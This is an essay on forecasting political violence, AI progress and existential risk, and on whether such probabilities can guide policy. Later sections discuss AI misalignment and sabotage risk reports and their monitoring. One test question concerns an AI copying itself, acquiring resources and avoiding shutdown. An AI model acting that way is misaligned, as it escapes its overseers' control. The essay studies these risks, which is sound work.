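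In *Predicting armed conflict*, published in *Science*, Cederman and Weidmann (2017) asked whether it was time to lower expectations. They doubted that researchers could forecast political violence from enormous amounts of news and social media data without a theory of how it starts. Such data might show that tension is rising, but predicting when and where fighting, which is rare, will break out is much harder. They were more hopeful about short-term forecasts within wars that had already begun.

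The main public test of these limits is ViEWS, an early-warning system run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). In its first prediction competition, teams from political science, economics, statistics and other fields had until September 2020 to forecast changes in the number of conflict deaths for October 2020 to March 2021. They also submitted "back-casts" for 2017 to 2019. The organisers asked teams to forecast changes because a team could otherwise score well by predicting that every war would carry on as before.

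PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* found that the models predicted the changes better than a baseline did. Models that captured how conflicts recur in the same places and spread to nearby ones did particularly well, even with very few other variables. The organisers concluded that some warning signs exist months in advance but that there is probably a limit to how well any model can do.

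*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes the next, more demanding competition. Teams forecast how many people would die each month in each country in fighting that involved at least one government, and how uncertain each forecast was. They submitted forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 by the end of June 2024, and the organisers locked them until the outcomes were known.

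The scoring rule gives teams a reason to be honest about uncertainty. If X and X′ are two random draws from a team's forecast and y is the actual number of deaths, the score is

average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

and a lower score is better. Suppose one team is certain that 100 people will die, while another sees an even chance of no deaths or 400. If 100 people die, the first team scores 0 and the second 100. If 300 die, the first scores 200 and the second 100 again. The second team's wide forecast costs it something when events are calm, and protects it from a large penalty when they aren't.

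One entry, *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), treated peace and war as states that a country moves between. It estimated the chance of each move, which is the hard part, and then the number of deaths in each state. If a peaceful country has a 1% chance of entering a war that would kill about 500 people a month, its average forecast is five deaths a month, which will almost never be right. The full forecast, a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of about 500, is much more informative.

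### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In a similar but smaller effort from June to October 2022, 169 people forecast the risks that AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change pose to humanity, and answered many shorter-term questions. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in one of these risks or in existential risk generally. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and debate, in which participants began alone, then worked in teams and read others' arguments. The organisers rewarded them both for accuracy and for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

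Superforecasters and experts disagreed most about AI. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, counting any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. The median AI expert gave 3%. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 2.1% and 12%. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap, even with rewards for being persuasive.

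By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome. The first three rows cover AI scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
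|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, by factors of 2.2 to 3.7. If the questions were independent, we could multiply the factors, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But they aren't independent, because all four results reflect the same surprise, the speed at which language models improved. If we treat them as one question, someone who had trusted both groups equally should now put about 70% to 80% of their trust in the experts on how fast AI will improve.

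The experts' advantage in forecasting AI didn't carry over to climate technology. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast had been $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both subjects, which made them more accurate only on AI. They may have known more about AI, or people who work on a technology may simply expect a lot from it.

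Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but the average individual forecaster was less accurate than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

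The institute also checked whether accuracy on short-term questions was correlated with forecasts for the end of the century. The correlations were all close to zero, so the scores give no good reason to prefer an extinction estimate of 0.38% to one of 3%, or the reverse. The experts' better record on AI benchmarks matters to an extinction forecast only because it bears on how soon very capable AI arrives. A superforecaster could accept a much earlier date and still think extinction is unlikely because people would keep control of the systems. The next section covers the institute's later research on why such forecasters disagree.

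### Milestones that came early

The largest errors were in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve an unsolved mathematical problem as hard as a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median estimate. An AI-assisted proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

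Todd, who writes about AI and expected faster progress than most people, had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel had given AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or helping substantially, by 2027 and a 20% chance by 2030. The median date given by the 17 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035.

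Metaculus, a public forecasting site, set stricter conditions than the others, requiring the AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Mathematics journals can take years to review a long proof, so the question could stay open well after the problem has been solved. The 2035 forecast may therefore have partly reflected expected delays in publication. The researchers' forecast of 2054 is harder to explain this way.

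AI models can also go from scoring near zero on a new benchmark to nearly solving it before forecasters have a trend to extend. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive reasoning puzzles, in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). For a forecaster in March, the speed at which AI systems had mastered earlier benchmarks would have been a better guide than the score of under 1%.

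Not everyone underestimated the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. Most had found it through a newsletter or social media account about AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The last four rows of the table, which come from Todd and the Forecasting Research Institute, cover the institute's panel of experts and superforecasters.

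| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks, end of 2025 (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software bugs, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
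| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem, 2025 | 2% | about 0.6% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), programming, end of 2026 | 14% (experts) | at least 33%, within weeks of the survey |
| Same test, end of 2030 | 33% (experts) | at least 33%, within weeks of the survey |
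| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The newsletter readers were close on benchmarks, though slightly too optimistic about one. But they underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated how much the public would worry. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", and OpenAI did raise it. People who follow AI closely can predict next year's test scores fairly well, but are less reliable at predicting what the scores will mean for the economy or safety.

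AI company leaders made the opposite mistake. Todd found that they were usually a little too optimistic, and suggests that what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18. Events have also moved more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that a group of forecasters published in 2025, at about 70% to 90% of its pace. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or output by now.

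### Why the errors continued

Forecasts in the newest surveys still tend to underestimate AI progress, though less than before. The expert panel forecast programming scores in late 2025, after three years of surprises. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the experts' forecast for 2030 soon after the survey closed. But the test had only 15 hard problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. One reader pointed out that earlier models had each solved one problem but had together solved three different ones, so the jump was smaller than it looked.

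In the survey of April and May 2026, the panel forecast how long a task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The evaluation group METR measures a task's length by how much time a human expert needs to do it. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the three groups' median forecasts were between 3 and 3.5 hours. By the second week of May, before the three-week survey closed, METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, already within the range of the medians for the end of the year.

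Todd gives two reasons for his errors that probably apply to others. In early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent acceleration in AI progress would last, so he reasonably chose forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also hadn't appreciated that scores often grow by a constant factor rather than a constant amount. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in a year and keeps doubling, it will reach 32% after four years, while a forecaster who adds two points a year will expect 10%. Doubling can't continue up to 100%, but it is a better assumption when scores are low.

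Most of these misses come from the same few years and the same burst of progress, so they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. They don't show that forecasters should always expect more than they now do. If progress slowed, many of the corrections that people are now making would turn out to be too large. Something similar happened in forecasting political instability, where a model that had done best in one decade did worse in the next.

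### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on Metaculus. The bots' average score per question relative to the professionals shows how quickly the gap closed. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

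| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the teams were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the latest one 93.5% of the time. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the ten best, so averaging didn't help when most of the forecasters were poor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on another test in July 2026.

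Typical questions in the spring season were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that the next task is to learn how forecasting skill declines as questions become less like these. For example, a forecast of a policy's effects is harder to check if the government never adopts the policy.

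In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute took the median forecast of four leading AI models for the chance that AI would cause the death of at least 10% of humanity. It was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The institute's human experts had answered a similar question that spring with 0.3%, 2% and 5%. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models' success in forecasting Tesla deliveries doesn't help us choose between them, or between them and the experts, just as short-term accuracy didn't help us choose between the people in the 2022 tournament.

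### Milestones give feedback and catastrophes rarely do

Forecasters do learn from outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in summer 2025, and again nine months later, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. The scale went up to 10, with electricity rated 8 and agriculture 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had made larger errors about AI than the experts in the 2022 tournament, made the larger correction.

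The first ten years provide almost no evidence about whose extinction forecasts are better. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast of extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. If each risk is spread evenly over the 78 years, the chance of no extinction in the first ten is 99.95% on the superforecasters' forecast and 99.61% on the experts'. Ten years without extinction would therefore favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003, whereas a single olympiad medal favoured the experts on AI progress by a factor of 3.7. If the risk grows as AI improves, the early years are even less informative.

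Smaller disasters can provide some feedback in the meantime. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, the study of 272 experts, set its threshold for catastrophe at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts." The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, there would be only a 15% chance that none caused a catastrophe in that time. Five years without one would then be moderate evidence that the experts had been too pessimistic.

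Faster AI progress or weaker safeguards would raise many of the risks together, so we would learn less from a clean record than if the risks were independent. The wording on intangible impacts also leaves room for disagreement over whether a disaster has occurred. A threshold based only on deaths and money would be easier to score, but the results would still mostly test forecasts of disasters about that size. A forecaster could be well calibrated on $100 billion losses and badly wrong about extinction.

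## Are such probabilities good enough to act on?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should disregard estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, because nobody can show that one estimate is better than another. They don't object to people making such forecasts or to companies using them. But they think a government that limits what people may do owes them an explanation, and that a probability alone doesn't provide one. If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking how they knew.

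### Three ways to defend a number

A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by counting similar events, by calculating from a theory, or by pointing to a record of accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for extinction from AI.

Car insurers can make useful estimates by counting past crashes, though the results might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they include. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is uniquely correct and that AI differs from car crashes only in degree, but they think the difference is enormous. Forecasters have tried using extinct animals, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, we can learn nothing from these about whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

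Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is a calculation of when computers will match the human brain's computing power, which assumes that AGI needs about that much. That assumption is much less certain than the physics of impacts, and it has no bearing on whether people could control AGI.

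That leaves the forecaster's record as a possible reason to trust the probability. Someone who has called many elections correctly has not shown any skill at predicting alien landings, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the same is true of AI extinction. They add that ordinary scoring rules barely penalize people who exaggerate rare dangers. In their thought experiment, forecaster F always gives the true probability, and forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so G is wrong about only one question in 100. To be 95% sure that F would come out ahead, we would need about a trillion forecasts from each under the Brier score, or about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

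The numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions, and luck outweighs the small difference in their skill. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under the logarithmic score, or 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. A cruder check needs only 300. If G gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events that are really one-in-a-million, almost certainly none will happen, and by the rule of three that record is hard to reconcile with 1%. Exaggeration about rare events can therefore be detected in general, but forecasters don't have 300 events that resemble extinction from AI, so this objection comes back to the lack of a reference class.

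Reciprocal scoring avoids the long wait for outcomes by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers. When researchers tested it on forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies, it worked as well as ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to fail where there is little evidence, because forecasters will predict one another by copying the last published median. The estimates would then converge without becoming more accurate.

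Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. These are fair concerns. Their claim that scoring rules push uncertain forecasters towards the top of their range is weaker. Someone who thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.5%. That is proportionally much nearer the top, but it is also the average that the rules of probability require. They don't examine why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict AI.

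### The number inside a decision

The blogger Scott Alexander has defended giving probabilities to events that can happen only once. If someone calls a Mars landing by 2050 "unlikely", they might mean 40% or one in a million, and a number removes the ambiguity. A probability doesn't have to indicate how much evidence supports it. Most people would say a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and they would say the same of a coin bent in an unknown direction, though they know much more about the fair one.

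Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him about the principle. They object that, in this case, forecasters turn vague fears into precise figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousandth of that or less.

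Refusing to name a figure doesn't remove it from the decision, though. Suppose a government can spend C on a measure that removes a share r of the risk of a disaster costing L. On expected cost alone, the measure is worth buying if the probability of the disaster is above

p* = C / (r × L)

If the measure costs $10 billion and would halve the risk of a $1 trillion disaster, p* is 2%. A minister who rejects it because nobody can know the probability makes the same choice as someone who thinks the probability is below 2%. The minister might have other reasons, such as who would have to pay, but rejecting the measure would be a mistake if the risk were 5%.

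A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a similar point. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk. The reader replied that if the estimates are so unreliable, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would make things worse, and that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high. I think the reader is right, because the reasons to distrust an estimate of 10% also apply to an estimate of 0.01%.

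### Why the same evidence may not produce agreement

A later, more technical objection is that reasoners who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and follow the rules of probability might still disagree, even with unlimited computing power. On this view, a probability is "canonical" if people who start from different but reasonable scientific frameworks reach much the same figure once they have seen the evidence. The chance of a huge asteroid strike is canonical, although nobody alive has seen one, because each new observation of an orbit narrows everyone's estimate. The chance of an AI catastrophe is "non-canonical" because the available evidence doesn't narrow estimates in this way.

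Years without a disaster do little to separate the rival views, as with the superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament. Suppose one forecaster starts at 20% and another at 0.1%. Both their theories predict that AI will keep improving for some years before any disaster, so a year without one barely changes either estimate. Economists call a quantity "partially identified" if even unlimited data could only narrow it to a range.

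Some evidence could even make the two forecasters disagree more. If an AI system discovers thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, one may see a dangerous attacker and the other a way to fix the flaws before criminals find them. They may also be forecasting different events. A common definition of existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but nobody could confirm that a loss is permanent, because humanity might still recover. Each forecaster has to predict something observable instead, and they may choose different things.

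Critics reply that we can learn a lot about AI risk from everyday facts about algorithms, economics and politics, since these are what people argue over when they disagree about it. The reply has merit because someone who expects AI systems to resist control should also expect different results from today's safety tests than someone who doesn't, whereas the objection assumes that the rival theories make the same predictions until the disaster. Whether such differences are large enough to bring people to agree is an empirical question.

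Critics who raise this objection suggest a remedy that depends on such differences. They say rival forecasters should agree in advance on an observable step that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on whether it would raise or lower their estimates. One suggested step is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources on its own.

### A search for evidence that would change minds

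The Forecasting Research Institute had already looked for such steps in April and May 2023, after the wide disagreements in its 2022 tournament. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes the project, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design the test together. The 22 participants were domain experts and general forecasters. The "concerned" group, all experts, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

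The two groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Averaged over its possible answers, one of the top questions could be expected to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project.

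The participants spent weeks on the arguments and understood the other side's, so poor communication doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. They differed little about what would happen by 2030, and more about the decades after that and about how the world works in general. The sceptics expected change to be slow and thought humanity would be very hard to wipe out. The concerned group thought AI systems much more capable than people could overcome that resilience.

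The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. For the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median chance of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) also highlights this finding. The question covered more kinds of harm than the one about 2100, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that part of the dispute is about timing. The dispute is no less important for governments, because many policies depend on timing.

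The experiment had only 22 participants, so it can't prove that no evidence would bring the groups together. But the participants were trying to find such evidence, so the result is still a bad sign for anyone hoping that the next few years will settle the matter.

### Deciding without a single number

A government can sometimes decide without settling the dispute, because it only needs to know whether the probability is above or below p*. The table uses invented costs and assumes a disaster that would cost $1 trillion.

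| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Threshold p* | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office that collects incident reports | $5 million | 1% | 0.05% | Adopt | Adopt |
| Independent tests before each major release | $10 billion | 50% | 2% | Reject | Adopt |
| Halt to development for a year | $100 billion | 50% | 20% | Reject | Reject |

If one minister puts the probability at 0.1% and another at 5%, they can still agree to open the office and reject the halt. Their disagreement matters only for the tests, which would save an average of $0.5 billion at the lower probability and $25 billion at the higher one.

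The threshold also depends on the size of the loss. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, p* for the tests falls to 0.2%. If someone treats extinction as an infinite loss because it would prevent all future lives, p* is zero and every measure that might help is worth any price. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. A government can avoid the problem by using a large but finite loss, though it then has to defend the figure.

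The share of risk removed is also hard to estimate because, as another reader of their essay pointed out, a forecast may already assume that people will act. If everyone expects engineers to divert an approaching asteroid, the chance of an impact is close to zero, but that is no reason to cancel the diversion. Climate researchers can compare policies with a baseline in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable in order to sell them. A regulator can still ask forecasters for two probabilities, one with the measure and one without it, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here.

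A minister who can't choose between 0.1% and 5% could use the whole range. This is an imprecise probability, a set of probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. The simplest rule is to adopt a measure if every probability in the set favours it. That settles the office and the halt but not the tests, so the minister needs another rule. One is to choose the option with the lowest worst-case expected cost. Without the tests, that cost is $50 billion (5% of $1 trillion). With them it is $35 billion ($10 billion for the tests and $25 billion for the remaining risk), so this rule favours the tests. Another is to minimise the largest regret, the extra expected cost of a wrong choice. Adopting the tests costs an extra $9.5 billion if the risk is 0.1%, and rejecting them costs an extra $15 billion if it is 5%, so this rule also favours the tests.

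Under both rules, whoever sets the top of the range has great influence. If one alarmed expert raises it from 5% to 40%, the halt also passes. The ends of the range therefore need as much justification as a single estimate would.

It helps to know which assumption creates the range. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of disaster at 10% if companies deploy AI systems that they can't reliably control and 0.1% if they don't. If q is the probability that they will, the total is

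p = 0.10q + 0.001(1 − q)

This is 1.1% when q is 10% and 5.05% when q is 50%, and it reaches the 2% threshold when q is about 19%. The minister can then ask whether the chance of such a deployment is clearly above or below one in five. That question is still hard, but companies' test results and past behaviour can help answer it.

### "Low", as a best guess

AI companies express their own judgements mostly in words. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In March 2026, METR (2026) reached much the same verdict on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's confidence rested partly on the model having been in use for weeks without a major incident, which is a very short record.

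The next full assessment was Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published it on 14 August and raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low". Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

The section on misalignment resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear plants and railways have long relied on safety cases. Anthropic claims, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. A critic can dispute any of these claims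 without offering a different overall probability.

However, readers can interpret these words very differently. One might take "very unlikely" to mean 8% and "somewhat likely" to mean 60%. The chance that misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is then 8% × 40%, or 3.2%. Another might take them to mean 1% and 80%, which gives 1% × 20%, or 0.2%. The 2% threshold for the tests in the table falls between these two results. People interpreted Khan's 15% differently too, but they all knew what figure she meant.

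In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

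They described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions.

The reason for the "low" rating is more useful than the rating itself. If the models are safe mainly because they can't do enough damage, the rating will no longer hold as they become more capable, and the next assessment can't simply reuse it. A rating based mainly on good safeguards might have lasted longer. The focus on current models also explains how Anthropic could call the risk low in August even though Evan Hubinger, one of its researchers, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. The company was rating the models it had by 15 July, while Hubinger's forecast covers ten years and includes models nobody has built.

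More evidence doesn't necessarily make these judgements easier. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from the published version had "multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

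Two of the main sets of AI rules from 2025 don't require numerical probabilities either. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to estimate the probability and severity of the most serious risks, but they can express the result as a numerical range, a matrix or a word such as "moderate". California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It doesn't require them to give a probability.

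How a company must act on an uncertain judgement may matter more than how it expresses that judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, who works on AI safety policy, that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. METR's October review supports continuing if a company may do so whenever its best guess is that the risk is low, but it is a reason to stop if the company must first show that the risk is low.
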